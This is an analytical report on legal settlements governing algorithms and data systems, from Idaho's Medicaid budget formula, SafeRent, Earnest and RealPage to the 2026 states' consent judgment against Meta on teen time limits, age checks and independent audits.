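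The plaintiffs had relied on a 2015 California statute that restricts such sharing, so the sheriff's duty would outlast the agreement. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because a plate-reader system normally keeps a list of the agencies that have access, and residents can request it under the state's public records law.

That list would not show when a California officer had looked up a plate as a favour to a federal agent. The news organization CalMatters reported in June 2025 that police in Southern California had shared plate data with federal agents more than 100 times in a single month. Marin's agreement does not bind those police forces. California's attorney general has had to pursue such cases one at a time, and in October 2025 sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with agencies in other states.

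### Predicted offenders in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a scoring system to list people, some of them teenagers, whom it considered likely to commit crimes. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly and cited families for minor violations such as overgrown grass. The *Tampa Bay Times* exposed the programme in 2020. A former deputy told the paper that the aim was to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue".

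Four people, represented by the libertarian law firm Institute for Justice, sued in 2021. In the December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office paid $105,000 and agreed not to revive the programme. It also admitted that the programme had violated the Constitution, which is unusual in a settlement.

The sheriff had already ended the programme, so the agreement, like Clearview's ban on private sales, mainly prevents a return to it. The admission may deter a revival better than a monitor would. Police officers often escape personal liability by arguing that the law was unclear when they acted, and the admission would make that argument hard for a Pasco deputy who took part in a new version of the programme.

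### Database errors and immigration detention

In 2012 the immigration agency ICE asked a Los Angeles jail to keep holding Gerardo Gonzalez, a U.S. citizen, after a database wrongly listed him as born in Mexico. In such a request, called a detainer, ICE asks a jail to hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise go free. Gonzalez sued, and the case became a class action.

In 2019, after a trial, a federal judge barred ICE from issuing detainers based on database searches alone, because the records were too unreliable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order in *Gonzalez v. ICE* (2020), finding that the judge had not properly assessed the databases as a whole. But it ruled that a neutral decision-maker must promptly review whether there is enough evidence to keep someone in jail.

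The parties later settled on the basis of that second ruling. The settlement provides for neutral review of the detainers that an ICE centre in Southern California issues to jails in much of the country. As in Detroit, the agency can keep using an imperfect system if someone checks the result. But a Detroit detective must find new evidence, while the neutral reviewer may have only the records that led to the detainer. A reviewer who reads the same mistaken birthplace can repeat the database's error, as Johnston repeated the software's.

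## Algorithms that decide on benefits, tenants, loans and rents, 2017 to 2026

Detroit's settlement changed what detectives may do with a face-recognition match but did not change the software. Four other agreements govern the algorithms themselves: a formula that set disability budgets in Idaho, a score that landlords used to choose tenants, a student lender's approval models, and software that recommends rents.

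These agreements contain four kinds of terms. Input terms specify which data a model may use, and testing terms require someone to measure how it performs. Output terms limit the results that reach the user. Procedure terms govern what staff do before and after the model runs.

### Idaho: a formula built on 733 records

Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and a computer program turns the answers into a budget. The program starts with a fixed sum, then adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

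In 2011 the state told many participants that their budgets would fall. According to the Associated Press (2016), officials first called the formula a trade secret, then offered to show it to 12 residents if they promised to keep it confidential. The residents refused and continued their lawsuit against the state health department, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action.

The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes how the department built the formula. The department began with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the roughly 2,200 left, 643 had an identity number that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or absurd, such as one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use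 only 733, about a fifth of the original 3,512. Nobody realized at the time that the other 265 lacked assessment data.

The department argued that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control. His argument was stronger, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for records that are systematically missing. The region around Caldwell, for example, was underrepresented because of a change in how it kept its database.

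The department's staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money, which would be roughly 360 to 540 people. Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand, and 62% of those budgets went up, but the department ended that process. The department also knew that the formula needed recalculating every year but had never recalculated it. A manager testified that the department had planned to test the formula regularly until lawyers advised it to stop during the litigation, so the lawsuit over the formula's errors helped to keep them in place.

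In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula violated the Constitution because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He told the department to work out a better formula with the plaintiffs' lawyers, expecting an agreement to be "far superior to any Court-imposed remedy".

### Nine years without a replacement

Winmill approved the resulting *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) in January 2017. The department promised to replace the formula with a new model in 24 steps and aimed to finish within 24 months. It also had to give the court a plan for regular testing. Until the new model was running, nobody's budget could fall below the highest that person had received since July 2011.

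That floor has been the most useful part of the agreement because it did not depend on the department finishing anything. It protects newcomers less well because they have no older budget. Their first budget, subject to appeal, presumably comes from the formula that Winmill found unreliable.

The department missed the 24-month goal, and in December 2020 the court set a deadline of June 2022. By then a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessments, and the department had chosen one of them, the SIS-A, as its new assessment. In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to have access to the user's manual, which they would need to challenge a score, but the association that publishes the SIS-A refused.

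In August 2023 the court ruled for the participants, finding that a plan to set budgets while hiding the manual "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) lists the options the ruling offered: the publisher could allow limited disclosure, independent assessors with access to the manual could help people appeal, or the state could find an assessment that was not secret. The publisher instead stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again. None of the agreement's 24 steps had required anyone to check, before choosing an assessment, whether participants could see how it worked.

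The plaintiffs asked Winmill to hold the department in contempt. The department replied that no court order had adopted the settlement, citing *Kokkonen*, a 1994 case on when judges lack the power to enforce a settlement. Winmill checked the file and found that he had approved the settlement aloud in 2017 but forgotten to sign the order both sides had drafted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) corrects the oversight retroactively. It also notes that the department had once said the agreement would become part of a consent decree.

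Winmill found the department in contempt on March 31, 2025, but called its defence of substantial compliance "a close call". He did not blame it for choosing the SIS-A, since nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. The department said that, because of federal pandemic aid, federal officials would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side until March 2024. Winmill faulted it for deciding to wait without looking for money to run both or asking the court for more time.

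Winmill imposed a mild sanction, ordering the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring the settlement. He refused to rewrite the interim rules on budgets because he thought this would further delay the new model. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform whole state departments.

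A special master, an expert appointed by the court, now oversees the search. In September 2025 the state had three candidate assessments and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). But the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), dated January, says that the department has gone "back to square one" and is still looking for a new model. The state had still not replaced the formula nine years after the settlement.

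The delay has had other costs. Winmill ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 in 2016, and they later received another $115,380 for the dispute over the deadline. In 2022 the legislature approved money for services linked to the new model. The January overview presents withdrawing that money as a way to save. Together with an earlier cut, the withdrawal would leave payment rates for some care providers 10% lower than in September 2025.

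### SafeRent: no score for voucher holders

In May 2022 Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued SafeRent, a company that screens tenants for landlords. Both had housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that cover most of a tenant's rent. Their main claim was that SafeRent's algorithm gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers (National Consumer Law Center, *Federal Lawsuit Alleges SafeRent Solutions Violated the Fair Housing Act*, 2022).

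SafeRent compares an applicant's three-digit SafeRent Score with the landlord's criteria and reports whether to approve the applicant, approve with conditions or decline. The company argued that housing discrimination law did not apply to a screening company. A judge largely rejected its motion to dismiss in July 2023, and the two sides signed a settlement in March 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including as much as $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. It did not admit fault and said it still believed its scores were lawful, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

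The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) restricts who may receive SafeRent's scores but does not require the company to repair its algorithm. Landlords who use the version sold as "affordable" no longer receive a score or a recommendation for any applicant. Landlords who use the "market" or "no-credit" version must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. Otherwise, they receive only the underlying information and have to judge it themselves. These terms apply beyond Massachusetts, although only people who had applied for housing there could claim money.

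SafeRent may score voucher holders again if it uses a score validated for them by the National Fair Housing Alliance, which sued Facebook over housing advertisements, or by a similar organization that both sides agree on. The clause does not define "valid". A score might predict unpaid rent fairly well among voucher holders and still give Black applicants lower marks, and the Alliance would have to decide whether such a score was valid.

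Landlords can get around the restriction in two obvious ways. They can submit a false certificate, because SafeRent does not have to check whether it is true. They can also switch from a SafeRent Score cutoff to a credit score cutoff, because SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company as long as it names the source. Landlords can then reject voucher holders for low credit scores, even though those scores predict whether people will repay loans and the voucher pays most of the rent.

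The terms last five years from the date SafeRent certifies that it has made the required changes. Those changes had to take effect within a year of signing, so the terms should expire by about spring 2030. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, announced that any new score SafeRent used after five years would need independent validation, but the signed text requires validation only during the five years. The court can enforce the deal for the same period under its *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024). After that, SafeRent may score voucher holders without anyone's approval, subject to housing law.

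### Earnest: tests, records and a list of models

Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest Operations without suing. In July 2025 Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell accepted an assurance of discontinuance, and Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied breaking the law.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that one of Earnest's models scored applicants for student loan refinancing, and that a better score brought a lower interest rate. Until September 2017 the model used the Cohort Default Rate, which measures how often borrowers from a college default, so an applicant with sound finances could lose points because others from the same college had not repaid. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected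 anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether that person could repay.

Earnest had stopped both practices before the agreement. The state also alleged that until 2018 employees could override the refinancing model, using a five-page list of factors with no written policy on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example, might get a discount. The state said that Earnest then designed a model for new loans, at least in part, to replicate the refinancing decisions. Removing a variable would not solve this problem, because such a model can pick up the old bias through other variables, as Facebook's Special Ad Audience did.

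Rejected applicants could not easily detect this. Employees chose the official reason for a rejection from a menu that did not always include the real one, so they sometimes picked another.

Earnest must now test its lending models for discrimination every year. Certain events, such as the launch of a new model or a credible complaint from an employee, can require an extra test. Each year it must also list every model it has used or developed, with the training data, settings, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must record the model's inputs and prediction, how staff used the prediction and, if Earnest made the loan, whether the borrower repaid. A new internal team oversees the work, and employees can report concerns about bias to it without retaliation.

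An investigator could use these records to reconstruct individual decisions, but could learn less from them about whether the model rejects the right people, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The testing clause also sets no numerical threshold for failure, whereas Meta has targets for its housing advertisements. Lenders generally may not ask student loan applicants about race, so Earnest will probably have to estimate it, as Meta does.

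Earnest must report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). Massachusetts relied on existing consumer protection and lending laws. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, told other lenders that the agreement was a roadmap to what regulators expect, so the agreement may influence companies it does not bind.

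### RealPage: rents and rivals' private data

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat. Many of these landlords compete with one another. According to a U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filing about one of them, Willow Bridge, landlords gave RealPage private data on their transactions. RealPage used the data both to train and to run its models, so one landlord's recommended rent could depend on what a rival had just charged. The government argued that this was likely to align the landlords' prices, in breach of antitrust law, even though they exchanged the information through a supplier rather than directly.

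In January 2025 the government filed a complaint against RealPage and six landlords, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It proposed a consent judgment with RealPage that November. Under its terms, the software may no longer use competitors' sensitive private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its models also may not estimate the effect of any area smaller than a state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

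An example with invented numbers shows what the age limit does. Ash and Birch are apartment buildings on the same street, and both use the software. In December 2025, Birch signs leases at $2,000 a month. Rents across the state rise by 3% over the next year, and in December 2026 Birch advertises apartments at $2,060. But a new tower has opened nearby, so Birch quietly offers new tenants one month free on a 12-month lease. A new tenant pays 11 × $2,060 = $22,660 for the year, or about $1,888 a month.

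A model with access to this week's leases could identify Birch's real price as $1,888. With a 12-month limit, the latest Birch lease it can use is for $2,000. Adding the state's 3% rise gives $2,060, which matches the advertised price but is $172 above the real one. Ash does not learn about the discount from the software, so Birch has a chance to win tenants with it before Ash responds.

If Birch had not offered the free month, the estimate of $2,060 would have been exactly right. The age limit hides a sudden change in a rival's price much better than it hides the usual level. Suppose a building's rent drifts away from the state trend by a random 1% in a typical month. Random monthly changes partly cancel out, so the typical gap grows with the square root of time:

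typical gap after 12 months = 1% × √12 ≈ 3.5%

On a rent of $2,000, that is an error of about $70, compared with $20 for month-old data. In a quiet market with a monthly drift of only 0.2%, the error after 12 months is about $14, so year-old data would still closely approximate a rival's current rent.

The age limit alone would therefore be weak in a stable market, where the other input terms matter more. The software is not allowed to look up Birch's sensitive private data when it sets Ash's rent. The rule on areas smaller than a state should also stop a model from learning, for instance, that landlords in one neighbourhood usually offer discounts in winter.

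RealPage also has to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. PolicyRisk's *DOJ Clamps Down on RealPage's Rent-Hiking Algorithm Shenanigans* says landlords must be able to reject a recommendation, and limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical. If software can raise a rent by 5% in one step but cut it by only 1%, rents will rise faster than they fall, whatever data the model uses.

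The judgment restricts RealPage's pricing software and also bars the company from surveying landlords to collect sensitive information and from discussing market trends based on private data at meetings about the software. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months.

To approve a federal antitrust settlement, a judge must find that it serves the public interest, after the public has had a chance to comment. The Justice Department received eight comments on its RealPage settlement and continued to defend the terms. On May 18, 2026, MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the judge's approval, though the summary under the headline calls the approval preliminary. The headline is more likely to be right about the federal settlement, since the statute provides for only one approval.

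The government has continued to settle with RealPage's customers. The judge had issued a final consent judgment against the landlord LivCor by July 1, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The department proposed one for Willow Bridge on July 6. These judgments matter because a judgment against RealPage alone would not stop landlords from sharing data through another company.

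### What an outsider could verify

The table sorts the main terms of the four agreements by kind.

| Kind of term | Idaho | SafeRent | Earnest | RealPage | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new assessment of needs | No limit on the data used | Yearly record of training data | No recent private data from rivals | Very little, except in Idaho |
| Testing | Regular tests under a plan the court approves | Outside validation before scoring voucher holders | Yearly tests for discrimination | A monitor checks compliance | Idaho's plan, once filed in court |
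| Outputs | Budgets may not fall below a floor | No score or recommendation for voucher holders | Results must comply with lending law | Symmetrical limits on price changes | Most of it, by the people affected |
| Staff procedure | Help with appeals | Certificates from landlords | An oversight team and a complaints channel | No surveys of landlords | Only what outsiders take part in |

Output terms are the easiest to check because the result reaches someone outside the organization. A participant in Idaho can compare this year's budget letter with earlier ones. A rental applicant rejected over a screening report can get a free copy under federal law and see whether it contains a SafeRent Score. Earnest's rejected applicants can check less, because they receive a reason but cannot tell whether it is the true one.

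How useful a testing requirement is depends on who sees the results. SafeRent needs approval from an organization with no stake in selling the score, which is a stronger check than a company's own test. Earnest does its own testing, and the public has little to compare its results with because student lenders, unlike mortgage lenders, don't have to report data on applicants' race and the outcome of each application.

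Outsiders can see whether a company follows some procedural terms. Landlords know whether SafeRent asks them for a certificate and whether RealPage still sends them surveys. But probably only Earnest's employees know whether its oversight team takes complaints seriously.

Input terms are the hardest for outsiders to check. The Idaho case is an exception because the court ruled that participants must be able to see how an assessment works. A tenant in the RealPage example sees the rent but not the data used to set it. If Ash cut its rents within days of every secret discount at Birch, that would suggest the software was still using recent private data. But a researcher would need both buildings' leases to notice the pattern, and only the landlords, RealPage and the monitor are likely to have them.

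## The states' consent judgment against Meta, August 2026

In August 2026 Meta agreed to lock users under 18 out of Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day, and to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Many of the terms, like Idaho's budget floor, have effects that the people concerned can see. For example, a parent will know whether a teenager's account closes at midnight. Outsiders will find it harder to check how well Meta estimates users' ages, so the states obtained numerical error limits and an auditor with access to Meta's raw data.

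### A trial that ended in its second week

An investigation of social media companies began in 2021, and nearly every attorney general in the country joined it. On October 24, 2023, a group of states sued Meta in the federal court for Northern California. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which accused Meta of using its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people while misleading the public about the risks. The states relied on their own laws against unfair and deceptive business practices and on the federal children's privacy statute, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. Meta replied that its actions had been reasonable and lawful.

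Meta tried to have the case dismissed under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The appeals court ruled that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear that argument, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. The states wanted changes to the apps and roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) by Clay Calvert, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

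The two sides settled on August 26, about two months before the trial was due to end. They had negotiated the terms for more than two years, with technical experts on each side. The trial probably determined when they settled. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, pointed to the evidence emerging in court and to a bill pending in California. Holly Grosshans, a lawyer for the same group, said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew. Mark Zuckerberg never testified, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

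Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land (2026). The parties' motion argued that the deal met the usual test of being fair, reasonable and lawful. Gonzalez Rogers knew the dispute well, having supervised the wider group of lawsuits since 2022 and just heard a week of evidence. But nobody outside the negotiations had time to read the final text and object. In New York, by contrast, hearings on the police guidelines led Judge Haight to refuse a deal, and the city came back with a better one.

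### Which states can take Meta back to court

The judgment names 29 states as plaintiffs. Another 18 states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled alongside them, for a total of 51 governments. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Some accounts therefore count 52 attorneys general and give the total as $18 billion. The list of states in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) omits only Texas, Florida and New Mexico.

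The difference between the 29 and the rest matters more for enforcement than for users. Gonzalez Rogers's judgment incorporates the whole settlement agreement, so the plaintiff states can treat a breach of any conduct term as a breach of a court order. This avoids two problems from earlier cases. Clearview's duty to filter photographs was in its contract but not in the judge's order, and in Idaho the judge forgot to sign the order that would have adopted the settlement.

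The 18 other states are not plaintiffs, so they lack a plaintiff's right to ask Gonzalez Rogers to hold Meta in contempt. Some of them, including Massachusetts and Tennessee, had sued Meta in their own courts and would need orders there to have the same power. In practice, one state among the 29 that is willing to enforce the judgment may be enough to protect teenagers throughout the group, since Meta is unlikely to build a weaker version of Instagram for Michigan than for Ohio.

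### What changes for a teenager

The table lists the main settings that Meta must apply to users under 18.

| Feature | Setting for users under 18 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours a day | A parent |
| Access at night | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Notifications during school | Off from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, August 15 to June 15 | A parent |
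| Counts of likes and reactions | Hidden | A parent |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Blocked | Nobody |
| Order of posts in the home feed | Chosen by Meta's software | The teenager or a parent |

Teenagers need a parent's permission to exceed the two-hour limit, and a parent who tires of the requests can raise it permanently. Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too heavily on parents and does too little about the design choices that keep children on the apps.

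The last row concerns the software that ranks posts in the feed, the most powerful automated system in the case. It uses what a user has watched and liked before to predict what will hold their attention. In every other row the protective setting is the default, but here the default stays as it was, and Meta only has to offer a second version of the feed that shows posts in chronological order and ignores the user's past behaviour.

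Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that this was "a major missed opportunity". She said that few people change a default and that the option covers only the home feed. She also doubts that a chronological feed is the right alternative, because users tend to dislike it. She would have let users choose the topics and people they want to see, and had the software work from those choices. EPIC goes further and would limit the personal data that a platform may use to shape anyone's feed, allowing heavier use only for adults who ask for it.

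These objections are strong. The states sued over features that they said encourage compulsive use, but the settlement limits how long the ranking software can show posts to a teenager each day and hardly restricts how it chooses them. Meta may still measure which posts keep 15-year-olds scrolling and show them similar ones. Jennifer King, a fellow at Stanford, noted that the settlement also leaves in place infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps moving down the page. The states can fairly answer that a daily time limit is easier to enforce than a rule about what an algorithm may optimize. A judge can see whether the app closed after 120 minutes, but would need expert evidence to decide whether a ranking formula was too engaging.

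The judgment also requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, a requirement that applies to people at Meta as well as to its software. Like the coverage targets for housing advertisements, which counted every advertisement equally, this metric counts every report equally. If teenagers file 1,000 reports in a day, 100 may wait longer than six hours, and the percentage alone does not prevent those from being the hardest and most serious ones. Responding within six hours also does not guarantee that the response is good.

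### How many teenagers an age check may miss

These settings don't help teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. The judgment therefore gives Meta a year to sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults, and it limits how often the sorting may be wrong. Licensed methods, presumably age checks that Meta obtains from outside suppliers, may misclassify as adults no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 and no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15.

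Such a check may pass up to 10% of users aged 16 and 17 as adults, and up to 3% of those aged 13 to 15, without any breach of the judgment. In a group of 1,000 teenagers, with 200 of each age from 13 to 17, that allows up to 18 errors among the younger three ages (600 × 3%) and 40 among the older two (400 × 10%). Up to 58 teenagers could therefore lose the daily limit, the night block and everything else in the table.

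The limits are lower for younger teenagers because they face greater danger and are easier to detect. It is rarely possible to tell someone aged 17 years and 11 months from an 18-year-old by their face or behaviour.

The two percentages cover only one kind of mistake, and a company can reduce it by making more of the other kind. Suppose a tool estimates age from a photograph, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A person of exactly 17 is typical of the older group. On a bell curve, 10% of results lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so to meet the limit Meta should accept as adults only those whose estimated age exceeds

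cutoff = 17 + 1.28 × 2 ≈ 19.6

With that cutoff, a person of exactly 15 would pass as an adult about 1% of the time, within the 3% limit. But the tool would also classify about 61% of 19-year-olds as teenagers. A less accurate tool, with a standard deviation of three years, could still meet both limits if Meta raised the cutoff to about 20.8. It would then misclassify 73% of 19-year-olds and 8% of 25-year-olds, while the more accurate tool would misclassify well under 1% of 25-year-olds.

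Those adults would have to accept a teenager's account or prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that the age checks will force Meta to collect more data on all its users and watch them more closely. The arithmetic supports her, since a strict limit on missed teenagers causes more young adults to be mistaken for teenagers. EPIC also sees a privacy risk in age checks, but it has long supported versions with strong safeguards. It welcomed the settlement's requirements that Meta collect as little data as possible, protect it well, make the checks work across different demographic groups and submit to yearly outside audits.

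An error limit for an age-check method also covers only the people who take the check, so it does not measure how many teenagers the whole system misses. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may never enter the figures if Meta never suspects them. To count such users, an auditor would need a separate sample of people whose real ages are known, whether or not Meta had flagged them.

### Training a model on children's data

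Training a model to find children under 13 presents a legal problem because the model needs data from children's accounts, which Meta is not supposed to hold without parental consent. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, the attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data this model needs. Meta's duty to develop, train and first test a prototype within a year depends on that release. The release is narrow, and a deletion rule limits how Meta handles the data.

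The FTC had ordered WW International to destroy any model built with children's data, whereas the states agreed in advance not to sue Meta over such a model. Meta's model has a different purpose, which is to get children off its platforms. The states' release also shows that regulators may find data they consider unlawful too useful to destroy. The release does not bind the FTC, which enforces the same statute and did not sign the agreement.

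### Clauses against ways around the limits

The judgment applies the two-hour daily limit to a teenager's combined use across accounts and provides for linking those accounts. If each account had its own limit, a teenager with two Instagram accounts and a Facebook account could get six hours a day. How well the combined limit works depends on how well Meta can recognize that accounts have the same owner. An account opened with a new email address on an old phone will be harder to link.

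Teenagers could also try to avoid the time limit by claiming to be adults. Calvert reports that the agreement defines a teen user as someone whose actual or "Meta-predicted" age is 13 to 17. Including predicted age matters because companies often know more about their users than the users have stated. If Meta's software predicts for advertising that a self-declared 22-year-old is 16, Meta can't easily rely on the stated birthday to avoid applying the time limit.

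A teenager might also pose as a parent. Since a parent can relax most of the settings, the protection depends partly on how Meta verifies that a supervising account belongs to a real parent. A fake parent account is more useful to a teenager than a false birthday, because it can relax the settings even when Meta knows the teenager is 14.

Meta must also maintain, review and improve its existing safety measures for teenagers, so that it can't meet its new duties while cutting back older ones. It may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta agrees to stricter terms with any of the states, all of them receive those terms within 30 days, according to Bansal and Hendrix. This stops Meta from satisfying the most determined state with terms that the others don't get.

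That clause has a counterpart that favours Meta. If a competitor settles comparable claims with a state on easier terms, the state must adjust its arrangement with Meta to match. For example, if a state let TikTok settle with a three-hour limit, Meta could ask that state for three hours too. The clause gives states a reason not to settle leniently with TikTok, but a single weak settlement could also loosen the rules for Meta.

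### How the audit works

A bipartisan State Committee of no more than six attorneys general's offices must first agree with Meta on a qualified and independent firm as auditor, so each side can refuse the other's candidate. The auditor then draws up a work plan setting out what it will examine and how.

To carry out the plan, the auditor may use Meta's staff, systems, internal documents and communications, and both raw and aggregated data. As written, this is much better access than Guidehouse had when it verified the housing targets from totals Meta supplied. An auditor with raw data can recalculate the totals and examine what they leave out.

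In an invented example, the auditor tests whether account linking works. It samples 10,000 teenagers' accounts from the raw data, looks for other accounts that use the same phones, and finds that 900 of the teenagers have a second account that Meta did not link. In emails, staff mention that the linking software ignores accounts less than a month old. The auditor shows Meta a draft report of these findings. Meta replies that 200 of the 900 phones are shared by families, and the auditor corrects the figure to 700 before issuing the final report. The public later reads a summary.

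If the auditor decides the failure is a material weakness, Meta has 30 days to produce a corrective plan, though the repair itself can take longer. The auditor's other recommendations are non-binding, so Meta could, for instance, decline to adopt a particular linking method. If the plan fails or Meta ignores it, the states have to go back to Gonzalez Rogers, and the audit report would probably be their main evidence.

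Showing Meta the draft lets engineers correct mistakes like the one involving shared phones, but it also lets Meta press for softer wording before anyone else reads it. The auditor can take concerns directly to the State Committee, which makes it harder for a serious finding to be dropped between the draft and the final version. PwC had no similar committee of law enforcers to contact when it assessed Facebook's privacy program.

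Meta also pays the auditor, as it did with PwC and Guidehouse. The states could pay instead, perhaps out of the settlement money, but a firm that hopes for more work from large technology companies would still have reason not to offend one. Joint selection reduces this problem because the firm also needs the states' approval, but Meta may use its veto to exclude the candidates most likely to challenge it.

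The confidentiality rules are harder to defend. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on online safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential. Parents then could not use the data to judge, for example, how often the platform puts children in contact with dangerous adults. There are good reasons to withhold some material, since raw data about teenagers is sensitive and a published description of how Meta links accounts would teach teenagers how to avoid it. But these reasons do not apply to the main results. Guidehouse's public reports gave the percentages for every target without identifying any users, and a summary of the new audit could do the same with the error limits and the six-hour response rate.

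Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, found that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though none thinks the arrangement is perfect. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, argues that someone independent should also measure the harm young people experience, because some of Meta's earlier safety features made little difference. The Wisconsin Department of Justice says the auditor and the states will assess how well the features work, as well as whether Meta has introduced them. That goes beyond what the FTC's assessors did for Facebook. But the settlement's numerical limits concern ages and response times, and it sets no targets for improving teenagers' sleep or reducing their encounters with predators.

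### Five-year terms in a ten-year agreement

Press accounts describe the settlement as lasting five years or ten. Both are right, because its parts run on different clocks.

| What runs | Length | Approximate end or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time for Meta to make the main product changes | Six months | Late February 2027 |
| Time to put the age checks in place | One year | Late August 2027 |
| Independent audit | Five years | 2031, or later if the period starts with the first audit |
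| Time limits, if rivals do not adopt similar ones | Five years | 2031 |
| The agreement as a whole, and the payments | Ten years | 2036 |

Calvert calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment", but the time limits may last only five years. A 13-year-old who joined Instagram in 2026 would be an adult by the time they lapse, and a child who was eight in 2026 would turn 13 too late to be covered.

The duties that continue after 2031 will include age checks, which are the hardest terms for an outsider to verify, but the auditor may be gone by then. If Meta breached the error limits in 2033, for example, the plaintiff states could still take it to court, but they would first have to discover the breach without routine access to the raw data.

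### The money that depends on Meta's rivals

Meta puts its total for the states, including Texas, at about $18 billion. According to Scientific American, Meta has agreed to pay roughly $12.7 billion of this and will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and each contribute the same sum. Without Texas, the guaranteed part is about $12 billion. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, depending on whether the condition is met, and has earmarked the money for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media.

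The three changes that count towards the condition are daily time limits, a night block and better age checks. According to Bansal and Hendrix, a rival can become bound to them through a settlement or consent decree, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. If the condition is met, Meta's own daily limit drops from two hours to one, and its night block grows from six hours to nine, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

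Accounts differ on which rivals count. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap, the maker of Snapchat, along with TikTok and YouTube. Calvert writes that the agreement's "core industry members" are Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok, and he links the payments to those two. Meta's public appeal also names only them. Snap may count towards the restrictions but not the payments, which would make sense because $5.3 billion is close to its annual revenue.

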